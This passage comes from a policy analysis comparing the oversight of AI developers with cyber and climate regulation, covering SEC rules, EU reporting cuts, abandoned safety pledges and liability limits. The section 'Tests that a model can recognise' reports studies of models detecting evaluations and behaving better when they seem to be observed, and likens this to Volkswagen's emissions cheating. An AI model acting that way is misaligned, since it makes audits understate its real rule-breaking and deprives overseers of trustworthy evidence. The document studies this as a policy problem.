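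Bank supervisors face the same problem. A bank-by-bank examination could find every bank's fraud detection adequate without showing that most of the banks rely on the same model. The OCC states that its framework does not imply that a bank must aggregate its AI risk, so federal examiners who use it may not see the total even within a single bank. DORA's supplier registers come closer to solving this, provided that banks record which model underlies each product they buy. A supervisor with that information could run an exercise in which the most widely used model fails simultaneously at every bank that uses it.

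## What happens to rules and pledges after adoption

American bank regulators withdrew their climate principles two years after issuing them. A binding rule is harder to remove, because the agency must propose the repeal, invite comments and give reasons that hold up in court. But opponents can often get much of what they want without a repeal.

| How a rule weakens | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
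| Litigation | A court suspends the rule or strikes it down | An appeals court blocked one of California's climate disclosure laws in November 2025 |
| Delay | Companies' duties start later | Colorado moved the start of its AI law from February to June 2026 |
| Narrower scope | Fewer companies have to comply | The EU exempted most companies from sustainability reporting |
| Non-enforcement | The duty remains but nobody punishes a breach | By May 2026 the SEC had penalised no company for a late or inadequate Item 1.05 filing |
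| Repeal | The duty disappears | The SEC has proposed to withdraw its climate rule |

A delay can lead to an exemption. After the Enron scandal, Congress required auditors to check public companies' controls over their accounts. The SEC kept postponing the requirement for small companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them permanently before any of them had complied.

### The SEC climate rule

The SEC adopted its climate rule on March 6, 2024, with three Democratic commissioners for it and two Republicans against, according to the Associated Press (2026). Opponents sued within days, as did environmental groups that thought the rule too weak. One appeals court briefly suspended it, and a lottery then sent all the cases to another, the Eighth Circuit. On April 4 the SEC itself suspended the rule until the litigation ended.

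On March 27, 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term, the SEC voted to stop defending the rule in court, but did not repeal it. In July it told the court that it had no plans to reconsider the rule and asked for a decision, according to a timeline by Harvard Law School's environmental and energy law programme. If the court had struck down the rule, the SEC would not have had to repeal it, and later commissioners would have found it much harder to bring back.

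The court would not do this for the SEC. In September 2025 it put the case on hold ("in abeyance") until the Commission either reconsidered the rule through the formal process or defended it again. Iowa and other states asked the court to resume the case and strike down the rule, but a judge refused on May 21, 2026. Eight days later the SEC proposed withdrawing the rule. The comment period closed on August 3, and the Commission does not appear to have taken a final vote since. The rule is therefore still suspended more than two and a half years after its adoption, and no company has had to follow it.

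The SEC argues that Congress never authorised the rule, and that detailed questions about climate oversight push companies to reorganise their boards, which is a matter for state law. Its most practical objection is that large companies would often have to pay to measure their emissions even if they ended up disclosing nothing. The rule required them to disclose emissions only if they were material, but a company often can't tell whether its emissions are material until it has measured them.

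On the SEC's authority, Dewey points out that the agency has long required companies to disclose risk factors, management's discussion of results and details of executives' stock pay, though none of these has a direct counterpart among the items Congress listed in the 1930s. She also disputes the SEC's description of materiality as inherently financial, since courts have treated corporate governance, legal violations and damage to a company's reputation as material. The SEC estimated the savings from withdrawal but not what investors would lose.

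Pension funds made a simpler argument about cost. Nina Chen works on climate finance for the New York City comptroller, whose office manages the investments of five retirement systems. She told Chemnick that large investors can have their asset managers question companies one by one, but that this is expensive and inefficient. Small investors can hardly do it at all. A coalition of state financial officers, however, welcomed the rule's withdrawal on the grounds that the SEC "is not a climate regulator", according to West Kentucky Star's *Financial officers applaud climate rule rescission*.

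The SEC's point about measurement is fair, though weaker for companies that already measure their emissions to satisfy European or Californian law. The argument about authority matters more for future rules. A later Commission could restore the rule if a court upholds the withdrawal only because the SEC is allowed to change its mind about costs and benefits, but it would need a new law from Congress if the court agrees that the SEC lacked authority. Dewey thinks the SEC is deliberately trying to limit its successors in this way.

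With three Republican commissioners and no Democrats, the SEC will probably complete the withdrawal by the end of 2027. Law360's *SEC Climate Rule Reversal May Spark Fresh Lawsuit* reports that investor advocates already question whether the withdrawal is legal. Dewey suggests it may be vulnerable because the SEC did not seriously consider keeping part of the rule, for example by applying it only to the largest companies. Courts expect agencies to consider reasonable alternatives.

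In September, the SEC (2026) also proposed to rescind the rule that lets shareholders put their own proposals on a company's ballot, which is another way for investors to raise climate and AI issues.

### Smaller duties in Europe, new ones in California

The EU's second sustainability reporting directive was meant to cover about 50,000 companies, in stages. The first group, mainly listed companies with more than 500 employees, reported for 2024. In April 2025 EU lawmakers postponed reporting for the later groups by two years. In February 2026 they limited the directive to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual revenue, which removed roughly 90 percent of the companies from its scope.

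An unlisted German manufacturer with 600 employees and €200 million in revenue, for example, would have published its first report in 2026, covering 2025, under the original timetable. The postponement moved that report to 2028, and the new limits then removed the requirement. If the manufacturer had hired consultants early, it would have wasted the money, while a company that had ignored the law would have lost nothing. Its managers may remember that when the next reporting law arrives.

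The European Commission argued that paperwork was making European companies less competitive. Unilever, Nestlé and several other large companies had publicly asked it not to reopen the rules, partly because they had already prepared for them. Europe's rules were much more demanding than those in the United States to begin with, and Dewey points out that the companies still covered after the cuts must in many respects report more than the SEC's rule would have required.

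California has partly filled the American gap with two laws from 2023, which apply to private as well as listed companies that do business in the state.

| | SB 253 | SB 261 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Annual revenue above $1 billion | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| What they must publish | Greenhouse gas emissions, including those of suppliers and customers from 2027 | Financial risks from climate change |
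| First deadline | August 2026 | January 2026, blocked by an appeals court |

Dewey puts the number of companies covered at about 5,000. The SEC's case that investors will still get climate information after the withdrawal depends partly on California's laws, which business groups are trying to overturn. The US Chamber of Commerce and ExxonMobil have sued separately, arguing that the laws violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak about climate change. The state regulator has also promised not to penalise incomplete emissions data in the first year, so even SB 253 began with weak enforcement.

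While it considered the Chamber's challenge, the appeals court blocked SB 261, which requires climate-risk reports, but let SB 253, which requires emissions totals, go ahead. One plausible reason is that an emissions total is a fact, whereas a risk report requires a company to express a judgement on a disputed subject. The distinction could also matter for SB 53, California's law for AI developers, which makes them describe how they assess catastrophic risks. That is closer to a risk report than to an emissions total, so a developer that wanted to challenge SB 53 on free-speech grounds would find the climate cases useful.

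### Why the cyber rule has lasted longer

Five banking and securities associations have twice asked the SEC to repeal requirements in its cyber rule. In May 2025 they asked it to repeal Item 1.05, which requires companies to report cyber incidents. They argue in the *Petition for Rulemaking*, published by the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), that the item forces companies to disclose incidents too early. In April 2026 they asked the SEC to repeal Item 1C as well, which requires an annual section on cybersecurity. They say in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) that Item 1C gives one type of risk "outsized weight". They also note that SEC chair Paul Atkins refused to create a separate disclosure item for AI, and argue that the same reasoning should apply to cyber risk.

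The associations also argue that disclosure creates a security risk, because companies name the officers who run their defences and criminals can use those names to write convincing fraudulent emails. They complain, too, that companies' sections have become so alike that they tell investors little. Both complaints can be true of different sentences, but they are in tension, since text that would fit any company gives little help to someone attacking a particular one. The associations have a stronger argument when they say that banks already report incidents confidentially to their supervisors, but that is a reason to exempt only banks. Without the requirement, a clothing company with no such supervisor would stop reporting.

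If the SEC won't repeal Item 1C, the associations want a narrower definition of a cyber incident, closer to the one bank supervisors use. Commissioner Mark Uyeda also favours a shorter section. He worries that the current one may end up "shaming or indirectly compelling companies to change practices", according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner.

So far, the SEC has left both items in force. Party politics can't explain why the cyber rule has done better than the climate rule, because the Commission adopted both rules by three votes to two. The SEC's current legal theory doesn't explain the difference either. The SEC objects that the climate rule singles out one category of risk and intrudes on how boards work, but both objections also apply to Item 1C.

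Timing explains more of the difference between the SEC's cyber and climate rules. Large companies began reporting cyber incidents in December 2023. By the time the presidency changed hands 13 months later, they had written their procedures and trained the people who decide which incidents are material, so a repeal would save them less. The first climate reports would have covered 2025 and appeared in early 2026, a year after the change. The cyber rule was also cheaper to comply with, and its opponents organised nothing like the litigation that gave the SEC a reason to suspend the climate rule.

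The SEC will probably have cut back or removed Item 1C of the cyber rule by the end of 2028, as part of Atkins's wider review of disclosure. Item 1.05 is more likely to survive in some form, because it covers only material incidents and so fits his view of what companies should disclose. If the SEC removes Item 1.05 and leaves Item 1C as it is, this reasoning is wrong.

### Pledges by banks and AI developers

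A company can usually drop a voluntary pledge without anyone's permission. In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with support from the United Nations. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. At its peak the alliance had more than 140 members, which held about 40 percent of the world's banking assets.

| Date | Event |
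|---|---|
| April 2021 | 43 banks found the alliance |
| October 2022 | 19 US state attorneys general demand documents from six large American members |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | All six leave, starting with Goldman Sachs |
| April 2025 | The remaining members loosen the requirement to aim for 1.5°C of warming |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays and UBS leave |
| October 2025 | The members vote to end the alliance |

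The attorneys general suggested that banks might be breaking the law by jointly limiting lending to fossil fuel companies. Harvard EELP noted in 2023 that antitrust law was becoming important to companies deciding whether to join a climate alliance. But the six American banks stayed in their climate alliance for more than two years after the attorneys general demanded documents, and left only after Trump won the 2024 election. The legal risk had existed throughout, so the main change was probably political.

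Leaving the alliance did not necessarily change a bank's lending. Several departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets. In *Business as Usual* (2024), Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez found that European banks with net-zero commitments had not cut lending to high-emission industries more than other banks had. If the pledge had little effect on lending, the main loss when it ended was a common standard by which outsiders could judge the banks.

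Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model became dangerous before adequate safeguards were ready. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this unilateral commitment. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors raced ahead. The new policy promises regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. It also allows a delay if Anthropic believes both that it is leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

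A simplified example shows why a company might sincerely want a pause but refuse to pause alone. Suppose two developers each face a 2 percent chance of an accident that would cost each $100 billion. If only one pauses, the chance falls to 1.5 percent, but it loses $5 billion in sales to its rival. If both pause, the chance falls to 0.5 percent, and each loses only $1 billion because neither can take the other's customers.

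A developer that pauses alone avoids $0.5 billion in expected losses and gives up $5 billion. If its rival pauses too, each avoids $1.5 billion and gives up $1 billion, so both are better off. But either could then restart in secret, recover its own sales and take the other's. An agreement to pause therefore lasts only if someone can check compliance and punish a breach. A bank that stops lending to a coal plant has much the same problem when another bank makes the loan.

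Critics can reasonably answer that competitors were already racing in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, and that the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold under pressure. Anthropic's defenders can say that publishing a change to the pledge is better than quietly breaking it. Both points support relying less on unilateral pledges, including those in the White House Accord.

OpenAI has a similar exit clause. In April 2025 it revised its safety framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause means the least careful leading developer can affect the others' standards. OpenAI did promise to announce any adjustment and to keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

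SB 53 requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but it doesn't stop them from weakening those frameworks. A developer that makes a significant change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can't abandon a promise unnoticed. By the end of 2028, at least one more leading developer will probably have loosened a published safety commitment and cited competition as a reason.

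### AI laws under pressure

The European Commission proposed to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. It wanted the start date to depend on when the standards were ready. The European Parliament and the member states backed a delay in spring 2026 but preferred fixed dates. A delay from August 2026 to December 2027 means that job applicants ranked by an employer's software wait 16 more months for the protection of the new duties.

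Some delay was defensible because the standards were late, and a company can't sensibly test its software against unfinished requirements. But the postponement came in a package of proposals to simplify EU law, much like the one that first delayed sustainability reports and then abolished most of them. The EU did not change the main duties for developers of general-purpose models, which had already taken effect.

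The main threat to state AI laws in the United States is preemption, in which a federal law overrides them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered too burdensome.

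Companies have a reasonable argument for a single national law, since a small software firm that sells in all 50 states might have to follow dozens of different definitions of AI. The argument is weaker against SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover only a few very large developers and share much of their wording. Dewey points out that the administration is inconsistent, because the SEC defends its climate withdrawal partly by appealing to the states' authority over companies, while executive orders try to limit state laws on both climate and AI.

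Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, which makes Congress less likely to override state AI laws without setting a national standard. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that strong federal AI legislation had become much more likely, but it would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. If Congress and the president can't agree, the state laws stay. They could also compromise by replacing state laws with a national standard. Whether that weakened oversight would depend on the standard, so comparing it with SB 53 clause by clause would be more informative than asking whether preemption had happened.

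The elections don't directly change the SEC. Democrats in Congress can question Atkins and restrict the agency's budget, but Trump could veto any bill that protected the climate rule.

### Do rules survive because companies benefit from them?

A common explanation for why some rules last is that the regulated companies come to benefit from them. A rule can help an honest company by exposing its dishonest rivals, or a large company when smaller competitors can't afford to comply. On this view, the cyber rule survives because companies have an interest in good security, and the climate rule failed because it mostly imposed costs.

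Companies' self-interest explains what happened to the pledges fairly well. Banks joined the alliance when membership improved their reputation and left when it became a political liability, and no law kept them in. Self-interest explains the rules less well. The banking associations see little benefit in the cyber rule and have twice asked for its repeal, but it remains in force. Companies do have an interest in good security, but they can have that without Item 1C. In Europe, Unilever and Nestlé wanted to keep the reporting rules, and the EU cut them anyway.

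Whether companies had started to comply before the main attempt to weaken a duty is a somewhat better predictor.

| Duty | Had companies started? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SEC cyber rule | Yes | In force, under review |
| AI Act, developers of general-purpose models | Yes | In force |
| EU sustainability reports, first group | Yes | Only the larger companies still report |
| EU sustainability reports, later groups | No | Postponed, then mostly abolished |
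| SEC climate rule | No | Suspended, withdrawal proposed |
| AI Act, high-risk uses | No | Postponed |
| Colorado AI law | No | Postponed |
| California SB 261 | No | Blocked during the appeal |
| California SB 253 | No | Went ahead |

Once companies have paid to set up a reporting system, they save less from a repeal, and their staff and advisers have reasons to keep the system. But lawmakers also tend to give the most expensive duties the latest start dates, and those duties might have attracted more opposition whenever they began. Europe's reporting directive allows a better comparison because similar duties started at different times for different companies. The EU released listed companies with 501 to 1,000 employees even though they had already begun to report, so an early start evidently protects a duty less when lawmakers cut by company size.

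SB 53 has the advantages that seem to matter most. It is already in force, costs large developers little, and had Anthropic's support. It also binds each developer's rivals, a benefit that banks did not get from their alliance. Its main duties will probably still apply at the end of 2028, under either state law or a federal law at least as strict. The AI Act's high-risk duties have none of these advantages and will probably shrink again before companies have to follow them. If those duties start in December 2027 with their original scope, a late start matters less than the climate record suggests.

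## Where AI risk breaks the comparison

The handling of cyber and climate risk can predict how institutions will treat AI only where the risks are alike in ways that affect those institutions. Hackers adapt, and greenhouse gas emissions mostly harm outsiders and can do lasting damage, so these traits don't set AI apart, though critics of such comparisons often say they do. The table covers only AI developers because the risks of using AI are closer to ordinary business risks.

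| Property | Cyber | Climate | AI developers | Which precedent shares it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Attack methods change within months | Decades | Abilities grow several-fold a year | Cyber, partly |
| Adaptive source of harm | Yes, attackers | No | Yes, attackers and possibly the model | Cyber |
| Harm to outsiders | Some, such as customers | Most of it | Most of it in a catastrophe | Climate |
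| Irreversible harm | Stolen data stays stolen, but most systems recover | Yes | Possible; nobody can recall a stolen model | Climate |
| Measurability | No agreed unit | Emissions in tonnes | No agreed unit of danger | Cyber |
| Responsible companies | Nearly all companies | Millions of emitters | Perhaps a dozen | Neither |
| Danger before any product is sold | Small at any one company | Small at any one company | Potentially very large | Neither |

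A dangerous AI model mostly threatens people outside the company that developed it, and nobody can measure the danger. Cyber risk is also difficult to measure, but a company pays for much of the damage itself and so has its own reasons to prevent it. Emissions also harm mostly outsiders, but a government can measure and tax them.

### The pace of progress

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a model's abilities by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete. A model with a 50 percent time horizon of one hour should succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. METR's original chart showed the leading models' horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

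If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*m*/*d*) during a rulemaking that takes *m* months. The last column of the table uses METR's older estimate, in which the horizon doubles more slowly.

| Measure | Months from proposal to adoption | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 9 | 4.8-fold | 2.4-fold |
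| SEC cyber rule | 17 | 19-fold | 5.4-fold |
| EU AI Act | 38 | About 720-fold | 43-fold |

If the SEC drafted an AI rule with one-hour tasks in mind and took as long to finish it as it took with the cyber rule, the leading models would, on the faster estimate, be managing 19-hour tasks by the final vote.

These factors describe tasks, mostly in software, that a computer can check, and models are weaker at work that needs judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measures in November. Newsroom America reports that models had to design new AI evaluations for the update, and that METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

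*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if both grew at the same speed, real work would trail the chart by only 20 months. But OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This is more damaging to the forecasts than the gap itself, although it covers a short period.

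Other evidence points to faster progress. After examining Anthropic from the inside, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research.

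Even on the slow estimate, a named test or a computing threshold may well be out of date before companies have to comply with it, so lawmakers have more reason than the SEC had to write general duties or leave the details to an agency. General duties last longer, but they also encourage boilerplate, as Item 1C did. A delay as long as those for cyber and climate rules would leave an AI rule further behind the technology, so predictions based on those delays are probably too optimistic about AI oversight.

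A letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September suggests one way around slow legislation. It asks all the leading developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work, with third parties checking compliance, while governments continue to act separately.

### Tests that a model can recognise

An outside check is useful only if the thing it tests behaves the same way afterwards. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised an official emissions test and fully cleaned a car's exhaust only during the test. About 11 million diesel cars had the software when the US government exposed the fraud in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' exhaust on the road. An AI model could also behave differently in tests than in use, even if nobody programmed it to.

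In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and computer work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than their predecessors.

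Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they appeared to be observed, and another in which a model's behaviour changed little when it remarked that it was being tested. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model's alignment because the model made such remarks so often that the results were unreliable.

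Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests as tests and always follows the rule in those. In 1,000 tests, an auditor would see about two breaches instead of ten. Running 10,000 tests would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.2 percent instead of 1 percent.

More frequent audits don't solve this problem either. In June, members of Congress from both parties published a draft bill that would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Target's security certificate was two months old when hackers entered its network, so a more recent inspection might have helped, but an audit of a model could already be misleading on the day the auditor signs it.

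Certificates and periodic audits will therefore probably be less informative about AI developers than about ordinary cybersecurity. Evaluators should learn more by staying inside a company and reading the records of real use, just as researchers learned more about Volkswagen's cars by testing them on the road.

### Models that never go on sale

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. Mills draws on more than two dozen unnamed sources, and also reports that employees are debating whether to keep future models for internal use and that some want to stop training new ones.

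The companies have confirmed parts of this account. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect it from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) notes that OpenAI has disclosed a September pause in training its most capable models.

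A rule that applies at release does not cover a model that stays inside the company. If a law requires a three-month safety review before release, a developer can still use the model from the first day to write code and design its successor. The review protects customers but not the outsiders whom an escaped model might attack. The Hugging Face break-in involved an internal prototype of this kind. A stricter review also gives a developer more reason to keep its best model in-house. The need for revenue limits this incentive, but developers could sell what the model produces without selling access to it.

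Anthropic's own proposals have expanded from deployment to training and internal use. In June it wanted the government to be able to block or delay dangerous deployments, according to Quartz (2026). Parekh reports that by November it wanted developers to assess every leading model when training or internal use begins, and the government to be able to stop a training run. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a company spokesperson told Mills. SB 53 already requires the largest developers to explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and to send the state periodic summaries, but it doesn't let the state stop that use.

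Outside reviewers with access to an AI developer's internal information still can't tell the public everything they learn. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had been made. Bank examiners also keep information confidential, but unlike METR, they can order the company they examine to change.

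By the end of 2028, at least one government will probably have passed a law that requires developers to test new models before using them internally. If every new testing requirement still applies only from release by then, lawmakers will have copied product safety law more closely than the 2026 incidents justify.

### Why a catastrophe looks small to shareholders

Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, *L* the harm it would do to outsiders and *V* the value of the company. Even if courts make the company pay as much as it can, the shareholders' expected loss each year is *p* × min(*L*, *V*). The table assumes a company worth $500 billion and a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe.

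| Harm to outsiders | Expected harm per year | Shareholders' expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $5 billion |

Once the harm exceeds the company's value, a worse catastrophe costs shareholders nothing more. Suppose a precaution costs $4 billion a year and halves the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe. It would prevent $50 billion of expected harm a year but save shareholders only $2.5 billion, so they would reject it on financial grounds.

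The materiality test has the same limit. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on its probability and its magnitude for the company. An expected loss of $5 billion is 1 percent of this company's value, so its investors might care more about a disappointing product. Filings written for investors will therefore understate catastrophic AI risk even if every sentence is accurate.

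Climate change also harms outsiders, but no single company's emissions could cause a global disaster in one year. A government can charge each emitter for its share as the damage builds up, but it couldn't collect $10 trillion from an AI developer left bankrupt by a disaster it caused.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal to borrow from nuclear liability law, which typically makes the plant's operator responsible for damage, caps the amount it owes and requires insurance or a government guarantee. This would get some money to victims, but a cap leaves the same gap in the operator's incentives, which is one reason nuclear plants also need licences and inspectors. Executives also have non-financial reasons to prevent harm, since they may care about strangers and could be among the victims.

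### A few companies to watch

Some differences should make AI developers easier to oversee than the companies in either precedent. CISA's draft rule on cyber incidents would have covered about 316,000 organisations. Anthropic's June framework, as Quartz describes it, would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, at companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending. If a dozen developers met those conditions, a regulator with 120 full-time examiners could assign ten to each. The same coverage under CISA's draft would take more than three million examiners.

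The supervision of large banks is a more realistic model for AI developers than it was for cyber risk across the economy, because there are so few developers to oversee. A regulator can learn how each company works instead of relying on standard forms. This should lead to more detailed oversight than the cyber record predicts, provided a government gives somebody the job.

The small number of leading developers has disadvantages too. Some are in China, where American examiners have no authority. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) points out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and alter. With so few developers, one bad update can affect thousands of customers at once.

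### Executives who ask for rules

The SEC's climate and cyber rules both faced organised business opposition, but several AI executives are asking for regulation. On November 30, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The table takes the details of these principles from Parekh, VandeHei and Allen.

| Principle | What it would require | Closest existing practice |
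|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when training or internal use begins | Banks' assessments of their own risks |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by agencies or licensed third parties, with government power to block a release or a training run | Aircraft certification |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with the access of employees | Bank examiners |
| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next | The 30 days the US drug regulator has to object before a first human trial |
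| Pacing | No further progress past a capability threshold until safeguards match it | Licences for nuclear plants |

Amodei opposes a general pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. Lotz reports that Anthropic is trying its own waiting period of only 14 days. On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Parekh notes that their plan includes no role for government and no enforcement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control.

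These requests make sense for companies that would slow down only if their rivals did too. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," Amodei wrote. A company could want such a law because it fears its own models or because it wants to burden its competitors, and the request alone doesn't show which motive is stronger.

Trump's adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small companies can't. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture these rules, since they originated them. Scientific American reports that sceptics read Anthropic's warnings as a business strategy that draws regulators' attention to the most advanced models while the company keeps racing to build them.

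Sacks is right that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller developers. A cost of $50 million a year would be 10 percent of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but 0.1 percent for one with $50 billion. However, the thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would exempt most of the small companies he mentions. The burden would fall hardest on a company that had just crossed the thresholds, which is a good reason to phase in the costs.

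One way to test a developer's motives is to see which parts of its proposal are complete. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI plan for describing the preemption of state laws in much more detail than measurement methods, thresholds or assessors. Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a "floor" that states could exceed, and says that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, so they are better evidence of his sincerity than his general warnings.

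Self-interested support can still produce a good rule. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals damaging the ozone layer, called for worldwide limits on them, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol the next year, and the ozone layer is recovering. Lawmakers could judge Amodei's proposals the same way, by asking what they would prevent and whether a cheaper rule would work as well.

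### Early warnings and public attention

The incidents of 2026 gave officials evidence of loss of control before any such accident had killed many people. Demonstrations of models' abilities have also influenced legislators. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, said Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model's hacking abilities persuaded her to support the June bill. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had sought a Democratic partner for months. This response is more encouraging than the SEC's slow response to the Yahoo and Equifax breaches. But Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected the bill within hours of its release, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected to its three-year freeze on state AI development laws.

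AI also gets far more political attention than cyber risk did, but attention helps opponents of regulation as well. The SEC's climate proposal drew far more comment letters than its cyber proposal, and only the cyber rule took effect. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House officials see AI's leading executives as a growing political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

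VandeHei and Allen complain that no new laws had passed 11 weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown. Eleven weeks is too short to prove much, since even SB 53 took nine months. But attention does fade. Hatz describes how, between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The American version, the Baruch Plan, failed amid Cold War tension and Soviet suspicion that it would lock in the US lead. High attention therefore makes both an unusually strong AI law and a bitter failure more likely over the next few years.

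### Aviation, nuclear power or medicines

Many writers would start from a different precedent. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the best analogy for AI, at least for now, is cars, aircraft or drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if companies design or operate them badly. He wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration.

| Model | How it works | What it predicts for AI | Where it fits badly |
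|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The regulator certifies a design before it carries passengers, and investigators study serious crashes | A certificate before release and a public report on each serious incident | An aircraft doesn't recognise a certification test |
| Nuclear power | The operator must show that a plant is safe before starting it, and inspectors work on site | A licence to train, with inspectors at each developer | AI tests can't yet give the certainty that nuclear regulators expect |
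| Medicines | A company tests a drug on successively larger groups, and the regulator can stop a trial or refuse approval | Controls on internal use, followed by gradual release | A drug trial rarely endangers anyone outside it |

The nuclear and medical models deal better with danger that arises before sale, because both let a regulator step in before the product reaches a customer. But both rely on mature testing, and Anthropic (2026) concedes that evaluating advanced AI is still a young discipline. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) discusses safety cases, the structured arguments that operators use to show a regulator that a plant is safe. Attempts to write them for AI have been few and hard to extend, and the examples the paper cites concern hypothetical systems.

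Critics of the nuclear analogy object that software is harder to detect than uranium, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments don't agree about the danger the way they did after Hiroshima. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the oversight of AI models in use with that of finance, medicines and aviation, and concludes that none is an exact match. Anyone who picks a precedent can find some resemblance to AI, and the choice of precedent often determines the recommendation.

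Hatz reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and defends the use of such analogies. She argues that they supply concepts, help identify failed policies to avoid and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if the two technologies are not closely alike. She also counts it as a useful lesson when a successful nuclear policy turns out not to suit AI. This is a good defence of using analogies to generate ideas but a weaker defence of using them to forecast, because if both a match and a mismatch count as lessons, no outcome can show that the analogy was wrong.

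The cyber and climate models predict guidance, disclosure and procedures, while the other three predict that a government agency must give permission. As of December 2026, the American record fits the first prediction better. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to publish plans and report incidents, and the White House Accord is voluntary.

The history of the licensing industries is also discouraging, because Congress usually acted only after a disaster. In 1938, a year after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, it required companies to show that drugs were safe before selling them. It created the FAA's forerunner in 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people. Nuclear power is the exception. Congress required licences for private reactors in 1954, before the first American commercial plant opened, but people had already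 seen what nuclear weapons could do.

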